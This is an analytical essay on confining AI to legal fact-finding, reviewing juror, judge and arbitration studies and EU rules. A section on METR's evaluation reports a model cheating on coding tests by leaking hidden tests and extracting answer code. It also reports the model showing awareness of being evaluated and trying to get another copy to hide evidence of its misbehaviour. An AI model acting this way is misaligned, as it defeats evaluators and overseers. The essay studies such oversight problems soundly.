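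The experiment used one type of bargain, and Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software. The models were giving advice, not deciding a lawsuit, and either recommendation could be lawful. Still, the experiment is the best evidence for separating facts from standards. A client could have trusted any of the five models with the arithmetic, but the advice on whether to keep the promise depended mainly on which company's model the client used.

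### Simulated jurors and skilled advocates

A general verdict combines finding facts with applying a standard, and Wu (2026) tested both steps together in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*. He used GPT-5.4 to write 500 controversial criminal cases, which a practicing lawyer checked, and profiles of 12 jurors who ranged from very conservative to very liberal. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played the jurors and made 432,000 decisions, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant.

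The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, depending on the model. It made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models, though usually by less than half a point on a 15-point severity scale. For Claude Opus 4.6, it made 13.7 percent of verdicts harsher and 7.9 percent milder, while GPT-5.5's changes were split almost evenly between harsher and milder. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

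A match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background had a more consistent effect than emotion or remorse. Simulated jurors tended to become more lenient after reading a statement from someone like themselves, and simulated conservative jurors were harsher overall. Wu notes that studies of human jurors have found similar patterns. But he told the models whom to imitate, so the results may show only that the models have learned what people expect a conservative juror to say. The simulated jurors also never deliberated. The checking procedure replaced any verdict that did not fit its stated reasons with a newly generated one, which made the models look more coherent than they were.

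The statements also contained evidence. In one, a defendant says her partner came at her with a bottle. A juror who believes this has a good reason to change the verdict, unlike one who is merely moved by her tone. An AI fact-finder would need to separate the evidence from the tone, and the overall change in verdicts doesn't show whether the models did.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, designed an experiment to measure how far an AI judge's decision depends on the skill of the advocate. They took 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Models of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. The researchers then changed which model argued for which side. A good judge has to be open to argument, but a judge is too easy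 to persuade if the weaker side wins whenever it has the better writer.

Suttle and Lillis also review earlier research, which found that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones, and that larger models and those trained to reason at length are harder to persuade. If the first finding holds in court, the driver's lawyer would find it easier to persuade a model that the driver wasn't careless than that the driver wasn't going 38 mph. This is another reason not to have the system apply the open standard, though human jurors might well be easier to persuade about carelessness too.

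### Facts and reasoning in the same test

A Polish exam allows a more direct comparison of the two skills. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the entrance exam for the national board that hears disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment in a practice case.

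The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. Their work scored 72 percent for factual correctness and under 40 percent for legal reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored over 97 percent at extracting formal details, such as whether someone had filed an appeal on time. Models that graded the written answers often disagreed with the official examiners.

People who want AI to report facts and humans to judge would hope for this pattern. But the exam supplied the facts, so the 72 percent measures how accurately the models handled a written account, not whether they could discover what happened. Getting more than a quarter of it wrong would also count against using them as fact-finders. Their weak legal reasoning in Polish procurement law may not predict how they would handle negligence, where the rule is short and is not the main difficulty.

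Newer models showed a similar gap in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded pieces of legal reasoning alongside three people. The models matched the human labels for whether something was present 96 to 98 percent of the time. Their quality scores correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The people barely agreed with one another on exact scores for comprehensiveness, so they gave the models an unclear standard to match. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, which could make a shared mistake look reliable.

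Other evidence suggests that models have become good at explaining law. In Salinas et al. (2026), law professors compared the answers that AI and other professors gave to students' questions. They tended to prefer the AI answers, and flagged 3.53 percent of them as harmful to students, compared with 12.06 percent of the professors' answers. Stanford University (2026) adds that the researchers matched the answers for length and structure, so the preference was probably not just for longer or tidier text.

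A good explanation for a student can present both sides of a question, but a court has to choose one. Even so, this result makes it harder to argue that legal standards should be left to people because models cannot reason about law. The contract experiment gives a better reason to leave them to people, since the models understood the problem but gave opposite advice.

### Which part of the work the evidence supports giving to AI

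The evidence more clearly supports having people apply open-ended legal standards than having AI find the facts. No experiment here gave a model a long record of conflicting testimony, checked its findings against what had really happened, and compared its accuracy with that of a judge or jury. The fact-checking study had known answers but did not involve witnesses or a human jury, and the mock-juror study compared models only with human ratings, without known answers. People who want an AI fact-finder therefore rely mainly on the hope that skill at reading and extracting text will carry over to deciding whom to believe.

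The models did best at applying fairly clear law to settled facts, a task the proposal would leave to humans. This gives some support to the reverse arrangement, in which people find the facts and AI applies the law. There is a decent case for letting a system work out which state's law governs an accident, or whether an appeal was late, if a person can check the result. That case does not extend to deciding whether someone was careless. Consistency is a good reason to trust a system when people already agree on the rule. When the standard is open, a model may give the same answer every time only because its developer's training, or one line of its instructions, has settled a question that the law left open.

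Many of these results are also getting old. No published study appears to have repeated *Judge AI*, the six experiments on law and fairness, Arbel's study, the contract experiment or the Polish examination with models from mid to late 2026. *Silicon Formalism* tested newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but used a different case. Wu and the human-rights study used more recent models but did not repeat an earlier experiment.

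The examination scores are probably the most out of date, since models have improved quickly at legal work. The disagreement about breaking contracts may last longer, because better calculation can't settle whether promises matter more than profit. It could also disappear or reverse with a new release, if a developer trains a model to talk about promises differently.

A better test would be to stage collisions at known speeds, take statements from people who watched, and add a data recorder that sometimes understates the speed. Models and mock jurors would each report the speed and how far the driver could see. Other people would then read one set of findings and decide whether the driver was careless. This would show whether models or mock jurors find the facts more accurately, and whether a model's choice between "150 feet" and "poor visibility" changes the verdict.

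## Confining an AI fact-finder: which court devices carry over

A system that did well in a test with staged collisions would have shown that it can report speeds. People who want to confine AI to finding facts need more than that. They argue that humans can safely use an AI fact-finder whose values they distrust, as long as humans keep the normative conclusions for themselves. The argument has four premises:

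1. Someone can word the findings without using the standard.
2. People can catch errors in the findings.
3. The human who applies the standard really makes the decision.
4. The AI fact-finder cannot steer the result by choosing which facts to report or how to describe them.

Courts have tried versions of all four on juries, experts and masters, and the fourth has the worst record. Jurors asked only to value stolen goods saved some thieves from hanging by setting the value too low for a death sentence.

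### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

People who test AI models already have to separate facts from standards. In June 2026, the research organization METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

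METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests for that task. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
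|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

The log records what the model did in each run, which is a matter of historical fact. Whether the model cheated is a mixed question, because someone has to decide whether submitting that code fits the definition of cheating. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task does not allow, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. How a run with cheating should count is a question about the rule, so reading the log can't settle it.

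Two people could agree on what happened in every run, including which runs involved cheating, and still report time horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20 because they score the cheating runs differently. The better scoring rule depends on what they want to know. A company that plans to leave the model alone with a long job needs to know how often it does the work as asked, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure. That rule is less suitable for someone worried about the most the model could do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had not found a shortcut. Counting those runs as successes could overstate the model's ability, because it treats finding the answer as equal to working it out.

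Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. A court in this position would order a new trial. METR could similarly close the loopholes and run the tasks again, though that would take time and the model might find others.

The findings of fact still matter a great deal. Under METR's usual rule, a run with undetected cheating counts as a success. An AI system that read the logs and overlooked half the cheating would therefore raise the estimate without anyone changing the definition or the rule.

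### Written questions for an AI evaluator

Suppose METR gave the logs to an AI evaluator and kept the decision about cheating for its staff. It might send the evaluator these questions about each run:

| Question | Does a standard slip in? |
|---|---|
| 1. Which files did the agent open, and when? | No |
| 2. Did any submission contain code that would reveal part of the hidden tests? Quote the code. | No, if METR lists the files that hold the tests |
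| 3. Did the task instructions forbid this? Quote the sentence. | Only if the instructions are unclear and someone has to interpret them |
| 4. Did the final answer use anything the agent learned this way? | No, though the evaluator may have to infer the answer |
| 5. Did the agent exploit a bug? | Yes. A "bug" is something the designers did not intend, and "exploit" suggests that using it was wrong |
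| 6. Did the agent know it was not supposed to do this? | Partly. What it knew is a historical fact, but "supposed to" refers to a standard |
| 7. Did the agent solve the task within the expected constraints? | Yes. This is the ultimate issue |

The first four questions show that the first premise is often true. METR could also fix question 6 by asking the evaluator to quote any passage in the agent's written reasoning that mentions the tests or the instructions. METR had access to that reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol.

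A form with only questions like the first four would leave gaps, like the one left by the jury that forgot to write that the car hit the pedestrian. Question 2 would miss an agent that read the expected answer somewhere else and never put suspicious code in a submission. Question 1 might reveal this, but only if the person reading a long list of files recognized the important one.

METR could add a final question to catch facts that the narrow questions leave out: "Is there anything else in the log that bears on whether the agent cheated?" To answer it, the evaluator would have to use its own idea of cheating to choose what to mention. It would probably be best to ask both the narrow questions and this broad one, and to treat the answer to the broad one only as advice about where in the log to look.

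Courts have found it hard to stop experts from stating conclusions. A ban on conclusions is in one respect easier to enforce against an AI system, because a simple program can reject any report containing "cheated" or "exploited" before anyone reads it, whereas a jury may hear the word before the judge can stop the witness. But the filter would let through "most agents that open this file are looking for the answers", which is close to the testimony about drug couriers in *Diaz*. Requiring quotations and counts would do more good than banning words, because "the agent opened the file 14 times" leaves less room for slant than "the agent repeatedly went back to the file".

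An AI system can also give a probability for each finding, which jurors never do. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett show why these numbers need care, using a hypothetical cyclist who is hurt swerving to avoid a speeding car. From a grainy image of the license plate, software estimates an 80 percent chance that the car belonged to Xavier, a delivery driver. The car either was his or wasn't, so that question has a correct answer. Another system compares the case with earlier ones and estimates an 80 percent chance that a court would treat Xavier as the delivery company's employee. This means courts would do so in about 80 of 100 such cases, and Casey and Niblett think there is no correct answer behind the number. They accept that a judge might turn the first number into a finding by asking whether it is above 50 percent. They reject that method for the second, partly because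 a plaintiff with an 80 percent chance of winning would then be certain to win.

The same difference would arise at METR. An AI fact-finder could report an 80 percent chance that the code revealed the hidden tests, which is a finding about the run. If it instead reported an 80 percent chance that METR's staff would call this cheating, it would be predicting the staff's judgment, and a busy reader could easily adopt that prediction as the answer.

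If the evaluator gave probabilities instead of filling in yes-or-no forms, METR's staff could also spot the conjunction problem, where two findings are each likely but probably not both true, and decide how to handle it. The probabilities would be useful only if the evaluator were well calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the findings it gave a 70 percent chance turned out to be true.

### Checking findings that nobody has time to read

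A trial judge has the advantage of seeing the witnesses, but an AI evaluator has no similar advantage over METR's staff, who can read the same logs. The staff would have little reason to accept a finding they thought was wrong, and could decide each question of fact afresh.

The difficulty is the number of findings. Suppose the agent attempts 100 tasks six times each, producing 600 logs, and a person needs an hour to read each one. Reading them all would take 15 weeks of full-time work, so METR would gain very little by using an AI evaluator.

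Checking a random sample takes less work and is a good way to detect frequent mistakes. If the evaluator got 30 of the 600 logs wrong, a person who checked 60 would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If it got only three wrong, the chance would fall to about 27 percent. Those three mistakes could matter a great deal if they all involved the longest tasks, where successes are few and each one has a large effect on the estimate. METR's staff should therefore read every log that strongly affects the result and a random sample of the rest.

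The best reason for deferring on facts is that a mistaken finding does less damage than a mistaken rule. That reason is also weaker for an AI fact-finder. A system that misreads one kind of log will probably misread it in every evaluation that uses the system, so its factual mistake spreads as a mistaken rule does.

This suggests reviewing the system's method closely and its individual findings more lightly. Before relying on the evaluator, METR could test it on runs where people had already established what the agent did, including some with cheating that is hard to spot. If it did well, the staff could accept an ordinary finding unless the quoted evidence clearly failed to support it. They would have to repeat the test whenever the evaluator or the agents changed, since an evaluator that recognizes old ways of cheating may miss new ones.

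Courts also get help that AI oversight often lacks, because the losing side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look for mistakes and pays its own lawyers to find them. A company whose model did badly in a test has the same reason to complain, but it has no reason to point out cheating that the testers missed. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR says their review did not change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

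### A fact-finder that knows what its answers will do

A report can mislead by leaving out an important fact even if every statement in it is true, and checking the statements one by one does little to prevent this. Courts tried to reduce this danger by not telling jurors which side an answer would help. An AI system could usually guess which side, though, and keeping it completely ignorant of the rule being applied would make it less useful.

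Testers can make an AI fact-finder find the same facts again under different conditions, which courts cannot do with a jury. They could give it a set of logs and say that runs with cheating will count as failures, then give it the same logs in a new session and say that those runs will count as successes. The findings should be the same, apart from ordinary variation between sessions. Testers could also remove the name of the company that made the agent and see whether the fact-finder becomes harsher or more lenient.

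A system could pass these tests and still slant its findings. If it always wrote "poor visibility" when it could have written "150 feet", changing the stated rule would not reveal the habit. It might also recognize that it was being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its own situation.

A second system could also look for facts that the first one left out, much as opposing lawyers do. Two copies of the same model would probably overlook the same things, as Kohli's panel of nine AI judges suggests. They might also cooperate. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to instruct another copy to hide evidence of its misbehavior. A model from a different developer would be better, and a person with access to the log would be better still.

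These methods make steering harder, but they do not make the fourth premise true. The premise is most plausible when the evidence is short enough for a person to see what the report omits, as with eight seconds of video, but people want an AI fact-finder mainly for evidence too long for them to read.

### The AI arbitrator and the human who signs

Some organizations already let AI do much more than find facts, and rely on a human to make the final decision. In arbitration, the two sides agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system for two-party construction disputes. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the association trained the system on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases.

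Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for moving a wall. Whether the owner asked for this in an email is a question of historical fact, while whether the email counts as the written change order the contract requires is a mixed question of fact and law. The AI arbitrator summarizes the claims and evidence, and both sides can correct the summaries. It then analyzes the main issues, applies the law and drafts an award. The draft would include its answers to both questions and the amount awarded. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.

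The arrangement therefore depends almost entirely on the third premise, that the human really decides. The American Arbitration Association promises "100% Human Judgment" on its web page *AI Arbitrator* and explains that the AI does not make decisions on its own. But under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides agree to let the AI make a "preliminary decision". The *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), in force at the launch, described the human as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision. The association added "revising as needed" in February 2026. This is a small improvement, though the earlier rules already let the arbitrator rewrite the draft.

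The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. By the association's own figures, the system makes cases 20 to 25 percent faster and 35 to 45 percent cheaper. A commentary on Mondaq raises the question of how arbitrators can review the AI's work effectively without losing the time it is supposed to save. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it may be wrong. She thinks arbitrators could gradually stop reasoning for themselves and merely validate the draft.

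Gorer relies on general research about behavior, not on evidence from these arbitrations. Giving some of the cases to a second arbitrator who has not seen the AI's draft would be a useful test. If the second arbitrator disagreed with the AI in 20 percent of them, while arbitrators who had seen the draft changed its result in only 2 percent, arbitrators would be accepting many results that a human working without the draft would not have reached.

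The association gives parties less protection against the AI arbitrator than a federal court gives them against a master. In federal court, parties can object to a master's report and require the judge to decide the disputed findings herself. In the association's AI cases, they never see the AI's analysis of the main issues or its draft award. Once the human has signed the award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors. They also agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in later lawsuits about the case. Like jurors after a general verdict, the arbitrator does not have to explain how the decision was reached.

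The AI arbitrator also selects the human arbitrator from the association's list. A court would not let a master choose the judge who reviews the master's report. The association limits the danger by removing an arbitrator if either side objects on grounds such as bias, but a person or a lottery could easily make the choice instead.

The system does have an excellent safeguard in that both sides check the AI's summaries of their claims and evidence, and each has a reason to complain if the AI leaves out a document that helps its case. This addresses the fourth premise better than anything METR could do with a second AI evaluator. The parties must also agree to use the process, and it may suit a builder who could not afford ordinary arbitration for a $40,000 dispute.

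The association could keep the summaries and still make the arbitrator's decision more independent. Before seeing the AI's answer, the arbitrator could read the summaries, decide whether the email was a change order, and write down a short reason. If the arbitrator and the AI disagreed, the arbitrator would have to explain the final choice. This would take some extra time, but the arbitrator would still avoid most of the sorting and summarizing.

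### The European Union's rules

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. In the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024), these include AI used by a judicial authority or on its behalf to assist in its work, which Burns Media summarizes as researching and interpreting facts and law and applying the law. According to the commentary on Mondaq, the duties would also extend to automated decisions in arbitration.

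European lawmakers therefore did not treat fact-finding as safer than the rest of a judge's work. A system that only reported the driver's speed to a court could be high-risk, just like one that reported whether he was careless. That seems right, because the speed may decide the case.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interprets these categories. The Act requires human involvement for high-risk systems, but under the draft that involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A court therefore could not avoid the duties by having a judge sign the system's output. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, explains that tools lawyers use for their own clients are outside this category because the lawyers are not acting on behalf of a judicial authority.

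The Act also exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, according to the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm. This is a better test than the label "fact" or "law", because it concerns how a report affects the result. A program that only put the exhibits in date order might qualify, but one that told the judge which witness to believe probably would not.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27 delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems in the listed areas, which include the administration of justice.

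### Whether AI can find facts at all

Some legal scholars think AI is unfit for both fact-finding and applying the law. If they are right, confining it to the facts still gives it a job it cannot do. A judge who hears witnesses has to follow what they mean, change the next question in light of the last answer, and notice hesitation or distress. The judge also compares each story with a lifetime's experience of how people behave. These scholars argue that a language model has learned patterns in text but understands none of it, and that it cannot know what a frightened witness is like because it has never been frightened. They accept that AI can sort and summarize documents, but they think its other failings are differences in kind that larger models will not remove.

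Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, make the narrower criticism that developers can improve a model's legal answers by giving it statutes and cases, but it can't learn from a statute whether a particular person was in a particular place at a particular time. They also point to the burden of proof, because a model that picks the likelier story when the evidence is weak may do so in a case that one side should legally lose for lack of proof.

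The broader objection overstates how much fact-finding depends on understanding. Casey and Niblett's point about the license plate applies here, because a finding of fact is either right or wrong, whatever went on inside the person or machine that made it. If a system reported the speeds of cars more accurately than juries do, the pedestrian would have little reason to care whether it knew what speed feels like. People also aren't very good at spotting liars, one of the skills AI is supposed to lack, and METR's logs contain no witnesses whose faces or voices anyone could read.

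The objection is stronger when someone has to question a witness and react to unexpected answers. The American Arbitration Association avoids that problem for now by accepting only cases without live witnesses. A driver may also want a person to hear his side before anyone calls him a liar, even if an AI would be more accurate. But neither point shows that AI cannot find facts from documents. Finding out whether it can requires tests against known answers, which researchers have barely begun.

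To address Linna and Linna's concern about weak evidence, the form for an AI fact-finder should allow the answer "the evidence does not settle this", and the humans who receive that answer should apply the burden of proof.
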